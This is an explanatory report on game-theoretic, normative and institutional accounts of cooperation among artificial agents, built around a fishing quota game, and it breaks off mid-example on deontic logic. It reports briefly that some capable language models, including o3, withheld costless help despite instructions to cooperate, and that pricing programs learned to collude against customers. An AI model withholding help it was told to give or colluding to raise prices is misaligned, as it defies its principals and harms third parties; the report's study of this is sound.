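# Norm-based, game-theoretic and institutional approaches to cooperation among artificial agents

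## Cooperation problems among artificial agents

Artificial agents are computer programs that pursue goals with some independence from the people who run them. Examples include trading programs, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and chatbot assistants built on large language models. When several agents share a road, a market or a fishing ground, all of them can often gain if each holds back a little, but each can gain still more if only the others hold back. Three research traditions explain why agents in that position sometimes cooperate. Game theory treats cooperation as an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that no agent has reason to leave on its own. Research on normative multi-agent systems gives agents explicit norms, which they can follow or break. Institutional economics studies how lasting systems of rules, with monitoring and enforcement, change agents' incentives. The traditions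 come from different disciplines, and their researchers disagree, sometimes without noticing, about what a rule is and why anyone follows one.

### Agents and open systems

Computer scientists had a working definition of an agent long before language models. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) uses the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition, in which an agent operates without direct human intervention, controls its own actions and internal state, reacts to its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. Current usage is looser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, includes only systems that do most of their tasks alone, though they may still turn to their users for critical decisions, and that act on the world through software tools instead of merely conversing. *Defining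 AI Agents* (2026) points out that most such systems are not fully autonomous and so fall short of the historical sense of the word. Questions of cooperation still arise for them, because an agent that asks its owner about large decisions still makes the small ones itself on its owner's behalf.

A multi-agent system is a collection of interacting agents. A company that builds every robot in a warehouse can give them all compatible instructions, but this is harder in an open system. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system open when outsiders do not know how its members work internally, the members need not share any idea of the common good, and nobody can predict their behaviour. (Other writers use "open" for systems that agents can enter and leave at will, which this definition does not require.) Electronic marketplaces are the standard example. Because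 different parties build the members and want different things, Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, expects frequent non-conformance, both accidental and deliberate. Language-model agents have made this situation common. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes businesses that use them to write software and deal with customers, and individuals who use them for everyday errands. These agents will meet agents that work for other parties.

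In the 1990s Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses developed an approach that comes close to programming a whole system to cooperate. Their "social laws" are restrictions, chosen before the system starts, on what each agent may do in each state. For instance, robots moving about a grid might have to follow traffic rules. A good set of laws keeps the system out of unacceptable states and leaves every agent a lawful way to reach its legitimate goals, as long as all the other agents obey the laws too. The designer of an open system cannot count on that obedience. This is Artikis and Pitt's main criticism of the approach, and they note that Shoham and Tennenholtz themselves conceded that agents do not always act lawfully.

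Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, doubt that changing agents' objectives will help where self-interested private parties develop their agents independently, since no one can change every agent's objectives. Making each agent faithful to its owner is not enough either, because conflicts between owners then become conflicts between their agents. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call getting an agent to serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) a "vertical" problem, and cooperation among agents with several principals a "horizontal" one.

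Artificial agents may fail to cooperate even when instructed to. In the experiments reported in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by helping each other and unconditional help was the best policy, yet some capable models withheld it. The private reasoning of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position", although the environment had no market. These word counts are only indirect evidence of why a model withheld help. Models that performed better met other agents' requests first.

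### Games and their equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is by that player's own standards. A strategy is a complete plan of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could raise its payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for any player, and a game may have several.

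Cooperation is impossible only where interests conflict completely, and such games are rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players, two actions each and payoffs reduced to rankings, and Dafoe and colleagues observe that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Three types of game cover most of what follows. In each table, the first number is the payoff of the agent choosing the row, and the second is that of the agent choosing the column.

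In a coordination game the agents want to match. Two cars approach each other on a narrow road:

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two agents can follow either of two equally good conventions, both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the difficulty is arriving at the same one. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. More capable agents can often resolve such mismatches by talking, but not when they have only a split second to act.

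The hawk-dove game, which biologists devised to model animals contesting food or territory, adds a conflict over who gets the better part. Suppose two delivery robots reach a charging point together:

| | Claim | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

A robot does better to yield if the other claims (0 against −1) and to claim if the other yields (4 against 2). So there are two equilibria in which one robot claims and the other yields, and each robot prefers the one in which it claims. In a third equilibrium, each robot claims at random with probability 2/3. Both then claim in an average of four encounters out of nine, and each robot's average payoff is 2/3, a third of what it would get from sharing.

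The remaining shape is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating and yet all do worse when none cooperates.

### The quota game

A simple social dilemma will serve as the worked example for all three traditions. Two agents, each managing a fishing boat for a different owner, draw on one stock of fish. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a rule that such a fishery might adopt: if the stock is *x* tonnes and the smallest viable stock is *y*, each of *n* fishers must catch less than (*x* − *y*)/*n*. With 100 tonnes in the water, 60 needed for renewal and two boats, the limit is 20 tonnes per boat. Each agent chooses either to restrain itself, staying under the limit, or to overuse:

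| | Restrain | Overuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Overuse** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent restrains, the row agent receives 5 from overuse and 3 from restraint. If the column agent overuses, the row agent receives 1 from overuse and 0 from restraint. Overuse is therefore better whatever the column agent does, which means it strictly dominates restraint. Uncertainty about the column agent's choice does not change this. If the column agent restrains with probability *p*, the row agent's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from overuse. The difference, 1 + *p*, is always positive and grows as the column agent becomes more likely to restrain. The column agent faces the same payoffs, so both overuse and receive 1 each, although both would have received 3 if they had restrained. Mutual overuse is the only Nash equilibrium.

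The game has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The players can agree to restrain themselves, but each gains 2 by breaking the agreement if it believes the other's promise, and 1 if it doubts it. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk" because nothing enforces them. Moving in turn does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that in the prisoner's dilemma the second player does best to defect whatever the first has done, and the first, foreseeing this, defects as well. This analysis assumes that the agents meet only once, and repeated play changes it.

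The dilemma also assumes separate interests. Suppose one company owned both boats and told each agent to maximise the joint catch value. Each agent's payoff would then be the sum of the two original payoffs, which is 6 for mutual restraint, 5 if one overuses and 2 if both do. Restraint would dominate, and the dilemma would disappear. In an open system, no one can give both sides that instruction. Language-model agents do run into this problem. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which groups of these agents fished a lake, grazed a common pasture or managed pollution. Even the best of the 15 models tested, all now old, kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

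### Regularity, compliance and obedience

The fishery could adopt a norm that no boat may take more than its quota. A norm is a standard for what the members of a group must, may or must not do, and they are able to break it. Boella and colleagues distinguish this from the other everyday sense of the word, an average or a widespread practice. The fishery's norm could exist even if every boat ignored it.

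Three fishing agents are subject to a quota of 20 tonnes, and each lands 18. The first has no representation of the quota and stays under it only because its boat has a small hold. The second could carry 30 tonnes and would like to, but expects a fine. The third could also carry 30, but stays under 20 because the rule requires it. Their identical catches form a regularity, which is a pattern in what agents do. All three agents comply, because compliance is any behaviour that matches a norm, whatever the reason. Only the third obeys, since obedience means complying because the norm, or the authority behind it, requires the act.

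The three agents behave differently when circumstances change. If the first gets a larger hold, it may well overfish. If the fines stop but the quota remains, the second will overfish and the third will not. If the quota is repealed, the third also loses its reason for restraint. An authority that sees only catch records under constant conditions cannot tell which kind of agent it is dealing with. In an open system, as Artikis and Pitt stress, it has no access to the agents' internal states and can only infer them.

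*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) uses a classification that partly overlaps with this one. It separates norm-unaware agents, which outside controls must keep in line, from norm-aware agents, which decide whether to comply based on their goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help make and revise norms by reasoning about the values behind them. The small-hold agent is norm-unaware and the fine-fearing agent is norm-aware. The obedient agent has no category of its own because the scheme sorts agents by what they can do with a norm rather than by why they follow it.

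### Social order without cooperation

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished social order from cooperation. On Castelfranchi's account, social order in the broad sense is any sufficiently stable pattern or structure at the level of the system, whether the agents reproduce it through their actions without planning to or some of them consciously orchestrate it. Designers usually have a desirable order in mind, but a pattern need not be desirable to count as social order. Mutual overuse in the quota game is a social order because each agent's conduct gives the other reason to continue, with a payoff of 1 each, for as long as the fish last.

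Cooperation can also harm people outside it. Many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing programs from 2017 onwards, and Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in duopolies. Pricing programs can learn that collusion is profitable without any developer intending it. The quota game can describe such a case with the same numbers if the two agents are sellers and "restrain" means holding back supply to keep the price up. The outcome worth 3 to each is then a cartel, and customers pay higher prices.

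### Three traditions

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its general mathematical form in 1944, and John Nash extended it in 1950. Economists at the time could analyse an agent that takes its environment as given, as a small firm takes the market price. They had no general method for cases in which each agent's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory was developed to analyse such cases, including the outcomes that nobody intended. A game-theoretic explanation of restraint in the quota game has to show that restraint is each agent's best reply to the others.

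The normative tradition comes from sociology and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in 1951. Boella and colleagues quote a 1993 complaint by the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa that specifications of computer systems mostly just ruled out illegal behaviour, and so did not specify what should happen when it occurred anyway. Deontic logic can describe an act as both forbidden and possible. Researchers combined it with agents that can decide whether to follow explicit norms, and began by asking how to make a system work efficiently while respecting the autonomy of its members. In the fishery, they would want to know how an agent represents the quota, how it weighs the quota against its own goals, and what happens if it lands 30 tonnes.

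Institutional economics began as the study of people and firms. Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost is a representative early work. In 1990, Douglass North described institutions as the "rules of the game" in a society, and Elinor Ostrom published a study of how communities govern common resources. Researchers in this field study why some groups secure the gains available from trade or a shared resource while others with similar interests squander them. Agent researchers adopted the idea partly because they were dissatisfied with their older tools. De Vos describes a move "from utility/game theory to institutions", arguing that games are relatively simple and negotiations are typically one-off encounters, whereas an institution has roles, sanctions and a record of what has happened. De Vos also sees a "fundamental tension" in this approach, because agents join an organisation for their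 own purposes but the organisation's purpose is independent of theirs.

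## The game-theoretic view of cooperation as equilibrium

On the game-theoretic view, a norm lasts because following it is each agent's best reply to what it expects the others to do. If two fishing crews each expect the other to keep to its quota, and neither can do better than keep to its own, the quotas will last without outside enforcement. Binmore (2007) argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* that only equilibria survive where agents' goals sometimes conflict and nobody outside the group enforces anything. He counts police officers and judges as players too, and argues that a society stops working in the long run if their duties conflict with their incentives.

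The quota game is an awkward case because its only equilibrium is mutual overuse. If two boats hold back season after season, a game theorist has to conclude that they are not playing the game as written. Binmore explains their restraint by their expectation of meeting again, while the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a norm changes their preferences. Both accounts grew out of work on an easier problem, in which agents want to match each other's choices and only have to work out how.

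### Lewis on convention

The philosopher David Lewis set out the basic idea in the 1969 book *Convention*, using game theory to sharpen a suggestion by David Hume. Hume had described two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised to. Explicit agreement cannot explain every convention, because people could hardly have agreed on what their first words meant without already having words.

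Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, concerns a regularity *R* in what the members of a population do in some recurring situation. *R* is a convention if five things hold whenever the situation arises, and it is common knowledge that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to *R*.
2. Everyone expects the rest to conform.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
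4. If all but one conform, everyone wants the last one to conform too.
5. Some other regularity, which nobody could follow together with *R*, would have the same property: if all but one followed it, everyone would want the last one to follow it.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Boats that keep right in a narrow channel satisfy the definition. Each skipper wants all the others to keep right, but would be just as happy keeping left if the others kept left. The fifth condition expresses Lewis's point that conventions are arbitrary. His final version replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", so the convention still exists if one skipper breaks it.

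Condition 4 requires more than a Nash equilibrium. If the two delivery robots at the charging point follow the rule that the first to arrive claims it and the other yields, neither gains by breaking the rule alone, so the rule is an equilibrium (a correlated one, with order of arrival as the shared signal). But the robot that arrives second would be better off if the first broke the rule and shared. It therefore does not prefer that everyone conform, and Lewis's definition excludes the rule. The economist Robert Sugden thinks such rules do arise as conventions, for instance of property, and that Lewis's definition is too narrow. Restraint in the one-shot quota game is not even a Nash equilibrium, because a boat that expects the other to show restraint would prefer not to do so itself.

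The definition describes a convention already in force. When two agents face a coordination game for the first time, knowing the payoffs and that they are both rational usually doesn't tell them which equilibrium to aim for. Lewis relied mainly on precedent, where agents do what worked last time. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling relied on focal points, options that stand out. Two boats that must meet on a coast with one lighthouse will probably both head for the lighthouse. Bicchieri (2006) objects in *The Rules We Live By* that this works only if the agents describe their situation in the same way and know that they do. For example, an agent whose chart shows depths but no landmarks can't use the lighthouse to choose a meeting point.

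Lewis expected conventions to become norms. A skipper who keeps left in a keep-right channel acts against everyone's preferences, including the skipper's own, so others will blame or distrust that skipper. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough, because rational agents could follow a Lewis convention forever without thinking that anyone ought to. She also argued that a real convention can persist when hardly anyone follows it, as a social circle's convention of sending thank-you notes may do. In this report's terms, Lewis explained a self-supporting regularity, which may or may not be backed by a norm.

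### Norms that answer dilemmas

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit extended the approach beyond coordination. She argues that certain norms are possible solutions to problems inherent in the structure of certain situations. She discusses prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems, and situations of inequality, which call for what she terms norms of partiality. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, matches these three situations with norms of honour, driving and private property, respectively.

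On this account, people in a dilemma cannot easily reach the outcome that is better for all of them without "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions". Sunstein (2015), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review for The New Rambler, gives the examples of paying income tax, voting, and not cutting across a neighbour's lawn. The need for a norm increases with the number of people involved, the difficulty of identifying them, and how often they face the dilemma. Sunstein still finds the account's treatment of dilemmas and coordination convincing after almost forty years, but considers its treatment of partiality unfinished.

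It is unclear whether Ullmann-Margalit's book explains why such norms exist or only what they are good for. Piper was unsure of its main thesis, since in places Ullmann-Margalit seems to mean only that these norms can be correlated with such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) groups the book with functionalist accounts and repeats the standard objections to them, that a norm's usefulness does not show that it arose because it was useful, and that many norms are useless or harmful.

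We also need to explain why agents would impose sanctions. In the quota game, a penalty of more than 2 would make overuse worse than restraint against a player that shows restraint. But if imposing the penalty lowers the punisher's own payoff, each player would rather leave it to others, which creates another social dilemma. A further norm requiring players to punish would itself need enforcing. Repeated play can avoid this problem because agents that will meet again can punish each other just by ceasing to cooperate.

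### The repeated quota game

Suppose the two boats fish the same water every season and the payoffs never change. (This ignores the fact that overfishing would shrink a real stock and lower later payoffs.) The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff next season. It can represent an agent's patience or the chance that there will be a next season.

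Both agents adopt what game theorists call the grim strategy. Each restrains as long as nobody has overused, and overuses for ever once anybody has. If both keep to it, each receives 3 every season:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that overuses instead gets 5 straight away. From then on the other overuses, and the offender can do no better than overuse too, for 1 a season:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

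Restraint is a best reply if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2.

An agent that overuses gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later season, and at δ = 1/2 those losses are together worth exactly 2 today. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 30 from restraint and 14 from overuse, so it restrains. One with a discount factor of 0.4 would get 5 from restraint and about 5.7 from overuse, so it overuses. If δ is the chance of another season, the threshold of 1/2 corresponds to an average of only two seasons, counting the present one. The threat of continued overuse is also credible, because once each boat expects the other to overuse, neither gains by restraining alone.

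The argument fails if both agents know which season is the last. Both will overuse the resource in that season because no other season follows it. Since that overuse is certain, neither has anything to lose by overusing in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

Under the grim strategy, one faulty catch report also ends cooperation for good. The boats could instead punish for a fixed number of seasons and then return to restraint. One season of punishment is too little for any δ below 1, because it lowers the offender's payoff by 2δ, less than the 2 it gained. Two seasons are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Forgiveness therefore requires more patient agents than the grim strategy does. Binmore finds something like the grim strategy in the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones to examine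 without written contracts and permanently exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. Punishments among people who know each other tend to be as small as possible, since the next offender may be a friend or oneself.

Besides being patient, the agents must expect to keep dealing with each other and be able to monitor each other easily. In Binmore's view, small bands of hunter-gatherers met these conditions. Open systems of artificial agents may not, because an agent that can leave after one season or come back under a new name is in effect still playing the one-shot game.

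### The folk theorem and the choice among equilibria

That derivation does not require the boats to restrain equally. Several game theorists noticed in the early 1950s how general the argument is, and they called the result the folk theorem because nobody could say whose it was. Any outcome of a one-shot game, or any pattern of outcomes over time, can be an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game if it gives each player on average at least its minimax payoff and the players are patient enough. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the others act to minimize its payoff. In the quota game it is 1, because the worst one boat can do to the other is overuse, and the other's best response is to overuse too. The proof follows the grim strategy. The players keep to the agreed pattern and hold anyone who departs from it to the minimax payoff from then on.

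Binmore calls the theorem "very reassuring" because it shows that selfish players can cooperate without outside enforcement. But the theorem also allows many other equilibria. Suppose boat B restrains every season while boat A alternates between restraint and overuse. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If B rebels, A overuses permanently and B falls to 1, so a patient B puts up with the arrangement. A could overuse in nearly two seasons out of three and B would still average more than 1. Taking turns at overuse, for 2.5 each, is also an equilibrium, and so is permanent mutual overuse. The theory excludes only arrangements that leave some boat with less than 1. On its own, it therefore predicts very little, since an observer could find the boats sharing equally, one boat exploiting the other, or the fishery in ruins, and report an equilibrium in each case.

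Binmore argues that norms exist to deal with this abundance of equilibria. Players need some way of settling on one, and they can leave the choice to a leader or follow a norm. Humanity's foraging ancestors had no leaders, and Binmore argues that they used fairness to coordinate, much as the French coordinate by driving on the right. Sharing food insures animals against hunger. Vampire bats, for example, share blood even with unrelated roostmates, and favour those that have helped them before. Humans call their own way of sharing fairness. Anthropologists broadly agree that pure foraging societies divided food, especially meat, on markedly equal terms, though with plenty of envy and some secret hoarding.

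Binmore also claims that everyday fairness norms share a common structure, which resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "original position". Each person asks which arrangement they would accept if they did not know which role would be theirs. In the fishery, an agent equally likely to manage A or B would expect 2.75 a season from the lopsided norm and 3 from equal restraint, so it would choose equal restraint. Fairness of this kind only helps select among the arrangements that the boats' ability to punish each other already makes stable. A fair arrangement outside that set would not last.

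The claim about a common structure is the most speculative part of the theory. The evidence for it comes from foragers, and Binmore doubts that societies after the invention of agriculture share any universal principles. Artificial agents have no foraging past, so they would have to get a common sense of fairness from their designers or their training.

### Bicchieri's conditional preferences

People often cooperate when repetition cannot be the reason, as when travellers tip at roadside diners they will never visit again. According to Grose and Paternotte (2013), in *Social Norms*, Binmore and Bicchieri disagree most deeply about whether to model norms with repeated games, as Binmore does, or with one-shot games, as Bicchieri does. Grose and Paternotte argue that the accounts cannot simply be combined, partly because Binmore and Bicchieri treat punishment differently.

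Bicchieri separates conventions from social norms by the games they begin from. A convention solves a coordination game, so following it is in each agent's interest anyway. A social norm applies to a mixed-motive game such as the quota game, where the agents could gain jointly but each is tempted to defect. Such a norm exists in a population if enough of its members know the rule, know that it applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they have two expectations:

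- an empirical expectation, that enough others follow the rule;
- a normative expectation, that enough others expect them to follow it and, for some agents, may also reward or punish them.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, state the normative expectation more strongly, as the belief that enough others think one *ought* to conform. A population follows the norm when enough members actually have these expectations and therefore prefer to conform. So a norm can exist while nobody follows it, which is impossible for a convention. Bicchieri's example comes from an anthropologist's study of the Ik, a starving people in East Africa. They repaired their roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would have had to repay, and hunted alone to avoid having to share their kills. The norm of reciprocity still influenced their behavior, although they avoided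 the situations in which they would have had to follow it.

Bicchieri expresses the preference for conforming as a utility function. For a player *i* and a combination of strategies *s*:

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max max {πₘ(s₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(s), 0}

Here πᵢ is the player's material payoff, and kᵢ ≥ 0 is its sensitivity to the norm. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is the action the norm prescribes for the violator *j*, given what everyone else does. The expression in braces is what another player *m* loses because *j* broke the norm. The outer maximum is taken over the cases in which the norm prescribes an action for *j*, and the inner one over all players except *j*. With two players and one norm, the formula is a player's own payoff minus *k* times the victim's loss.

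Let the norm in the quota game be to restrain if the other restrains. When one boat overuses alone, the victim gets 0 where it would have had 3, a loss of 3. If both agents have the same *k*, the payoffs become:

| | Restrain | Overuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | −3*k*, 5 − 3*k* |
| **Overuse** | 5 − 3*k*, −3*k* | 1, 1 |

Restraint is the best reply to restraint if 3 > 5 − 3*k*, or *k* > 2/3. In general, *k* must exceed the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the loss the cooperator suffers, here (5 − 3)/(3 − 0). Overuse remains the best reply to overuse, because 1 > −3*k*. When *k* > 2/3, the dilemma therefore becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual overuse.

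An agent with a high *k* restrains itself only if it also expects the other agent to do so. The function counts the victim's loss against the victim as well as the violator, on the assumption that anyone who cares about a norm dislikes being cheated. An agent with *k* = 1 therefore restrains itself only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 4/5. With *k* = 2 the threshold is 7/11, and it stays above one half however large *k* is. (Bicchieri gives one half as the threshold in a similar example, but the payoffs printed there for *k* = 2 imply 5/7.) Strangers who care about the norm may still overuse the resource because they doubt each other.

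Talking may not get the agents out of mutual overuse. Binmore shows why with another coordination game, the stag hunt, in which hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or go after hares alone. Even a hunter who plans to desert gains if the others stay, so every hunter promises to stay and the promises carry no information. The same is true of the quota game for *k* between 2/3 and 4/3, where an agent that means to overuse still gets more if the other restrains. Above 4/3 it gets less, since 5 − 3*k* is then below 1, so it has no reason to lie and a promise to restrain becomes credible. Credible promises therefore require a higher sensitivity than cooperation does.

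Laboratory evidence fits this account fairly well but does not prove it. When people play a social dilemma several times, cooperation starts high and collapses once some players defect. Bicchieri attributes this to conditional followers, who trust others at first and then revise their expectations. But a purely selfish player may also cooperate early on if it is not common knowledge that everybody is selfish, so the two types look the same until somebody defects. To separate norm-following from benevolence, Bicchieri proposes an experiment in which people who cooperate when they expect cooperation can only exploit or be exploited. A benevolent person should accept being exploited if the loss is small, whereas someone who merely follows a cooperative norm has no reason to.

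One weakness of the function is that it leaves out expectations, which are so important in the verbal account. They enter only when the agent estimates what the other will do. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a 2015 version that fixes this by removing the norm term if an agent does not believe that all the others will follow some rule, which leaves only the material payoff.

### Obedience and order

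Of the three fishing agents that each landed 18 tonnes, one stayed under the quota because the rule required it. Binmore's theory has no separate place for that motive. Payoffs in Binmore's sense record what an agent would choose, whatever its reasons, so any consistent behaviour counts as maximising something. An agent that respects the quota for its own sake has a higher payoff from restraint than the printed table shows. The theory can still distinguish this agent from the one that fears a fine, because they would choose differently if the fines stopped, but it represents the difference as one of payoffs and treats obedience as one more best reply. This makes the view very hard to refute, because if an agent obeys to its own great disadvantage, the theory implies that someone wrote down its payoffs wrongly.

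Bicchieri allows for more motives. Some agents follow a norm from fear, some because they like to please, and some because they accept others' expectations as legitimate, in which case sanctions don't matter. Bicchieri offers a "rational reconstruction" of norm-following, so agents need not deliberate. They may follow a norm out of habit, as long as they would drop it if their expectations changed. But *k* is a single number, and two agents may have the same *k* for quite different reasons. *Norms as Equilibria* fairly describes the theory as an attempt to make room for choices that go against an agent's preferences by transforming the preferences. Once the preferences have changed, however, following the norm is no longer a sacrifice, and the equation does not explain why the agent came to care about it. The theory also does not cover an agent that keeps the rule whatever others do, since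 Bicchieri counts unconditional commitments as personal or moral norms.

On this view, social order is an equilibrium that can be stable even when hardly anyone likes it. Bicchieri describes norms that everyone follows although most people privately dislike them, each assuming that the others comply out of conviction. Binmore similarly explains why corruption is so hard to root out. When nearly everyone is guilty, any one offender is unlikely to be punished, so even harsh penalties deter few people.

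### Bad equilibria and unexplained expectations

If norms are equilibria, mutual overuse in the quota game would be a norm, even though nobody in the fishery need think that boats should overuse or blame one that does not. Binmore can answer that a norm selects among equilibria, and the one-shot game has only one. This answer does not work for the repeated game, which has a great many equilibria, including permanent overuse. A group could settle on permanent overuse by precedent, just as it settles on which side of the road to drive on.

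Bicchieri's answer is better. Only empirical expectations support mutual overuse, while a social norm also needs normative ones. The same test rules out harmless regularities, such as people in Pittsburgh wearing coats in winter. They expect each other to do so, but these expectations don't affect anyone's decision to wear one. However, equilibrium now explains only why a norm is stable. A belief about what people think one ought to do distinguishes the norm from any other equilibrium, and Bicchieri sets aside the question of what grounds that "ought".

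A second difficulty is that the theory does not explain why each boat expects the others to show restraint, which is its reason for showing restraint itself. Bicchieri criticises equilibrium accounts of norms on these grounds, calling them "both inescapably static and epistemically inadequate". Lewis's answer was that agents project the past into the future. But any stretch of past behaviour fits many rules, so this works only if the agents share a sense of which patterns are worth projecting. Binmore's answer is that players need not reason their way to an equilibrium, because any process that keeps moving them towards strategies with higher payoffs, whether evolution or trial and error, can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. Songbirds divide up territory this way without knowing that they are in a game.

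That is a good reason to expect agents with a long shared history to reach some equilibrium and to expect each other to follow it. Which equilibrium they reach depends on that history, and agents built by different companies may not have a shared history. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that blocked the emergency vehicle had each learned a good convention and had a precedent for pulling over where they did.

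## The normative view of obedience to explicit norms

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems start from an explicit norm, written where an agent can consult it, and ask how the agent gets from the norm to an action. The agent has to recognise that the norm exists, work out whether it applies, weigh it against its other goals, and then comply or not. Bicchieri's theory represents respect for a norm as a term in the agent's payoffs, whereas these researchers treat the norm as a separate item in the agent's reasoning, which the agent can know, accept and still break.

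### Norms and constraints

In the definition Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre used in 2007, a normative multi-agent system combines a multi-agent system with one or more normative systems. The agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems specify how, and how far, the agents may change them. Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2013) point out in *Norms in MAS* that "explicitly" can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, the agents themselves hold the norms in a form they can reason about. The weak reading requires only that the norms appear in the specification of the whole system, but it risks counting every design requirement, even a robot's battery life, as a norm.

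If the quota, "catch less than 20 tonnes", were written as an ordinary constraint, the specification would only rule out violations. Meyer and Wieringa complained that such specifications give no guidance once a violation has happened. A normative system can record that a boat has landed 30 tonnes and should not have, and can attach consequences to that.

Permissions are a further difficulty, because a permission excludes nothing. Adding "boats may fish at night" to a list of constraints has no effect if nothing on the list forbade night fishing. But permissions matter in a system with several levels of authority. If the assembly of boat owners permits night fishing, the harbour master can no longer ban it. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin used a game between a king, a minister and a subject to explain why normative systems need permissions.

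Norms can also change while the system is running. Agents may vote on them, and a system that detects frequent violations of the quota could propose a vote. The way a norm is removed determines whether it still applies to past cases. Suppose a boat landed 22 tonnes in March and paid a fine, and in June the owners scrap the quota. If they abrogate it, the quota still governs everything that happened before June, and the fine stands. If they annul it, the quota is treated as though it had never existed, and the boat's owner can ask for the money back. An agent that reasons about past seasons therefore cannot simply delete an old rule.

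### Regulative, constitutive and procedural norms

Regulative norms require, forbid or permit actions. An example is "Each boat must land less than 20 tonnes", which concerns something boats could do even if the fishery had no rules.

Constitutive norms create the categories that regulative norms use. They typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C", a formula associated with the philosopher John Searle. In the fishery, fish that cross the harbour scale count as landed catch for the current season. Without such a norm, a boat could hand 5 tonnes to another vessel at sea and dispute whether it had landed them. A constitutive norm can also change whether a catch is restraint or overuse in the quota game. Suppose the annual survey counts as the official estimate of the stock. If the survey gives 100 tonnes, the limit is 20 and a catch of 18 is restraint. If the next survey gives 90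 tonnes, the limit falls to 15 and a catch of 18 is overuse.

Constitutive norms also confer powers, which are easy to confuse with permissions. Balke and colleagues give the example of a priest whose church forbids marrying a mixed-religion couple unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If the priest marries them without the promise, the church may punish the priest, but the marriage is valid. Similarly, an inspector who closes the fishery without the required consultation may have broken a rule, yet the closure may still be valid. A designer who represents only agents' permissions will get such cases wrong.

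Procedural norms direct the agents that apply the other norms. The fishery might require two inspectors to weigh a catch before anyone can issue a fine. A fine based on one inspector's reading would then be void, even if the boat really had taken 30 tonnes. The payoff table of the quota game omits both the constitutive norms that define its rows and columns and the procedural norms that determine when a penalty may change its payoffs.

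### What deontic logic adds

In deontic logic, O(A) means "A is obligatory" and P(A) means "A is permitted". In the standard version, A is obligatory if it holds in every ideal situation and permitted if it holds in at least one. Anything obligatory is therefore also permitted, provided at least one ideal situation exists. But the actual situation may not be ideal, so O(A) is consistent with not-A, and a violation can be described without contradiction.

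Norms about what to do after a violation, usually called contrary-to-duty obligations, cause difficulties. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such norms in current law. For example, when an organisation that certifies AI systems fails in its duties, the Act obliges a national authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw the organisation's status.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot handle these obligations. Let *s* mean that a boat stays under its quota and *r* that it files an excess-catch report:

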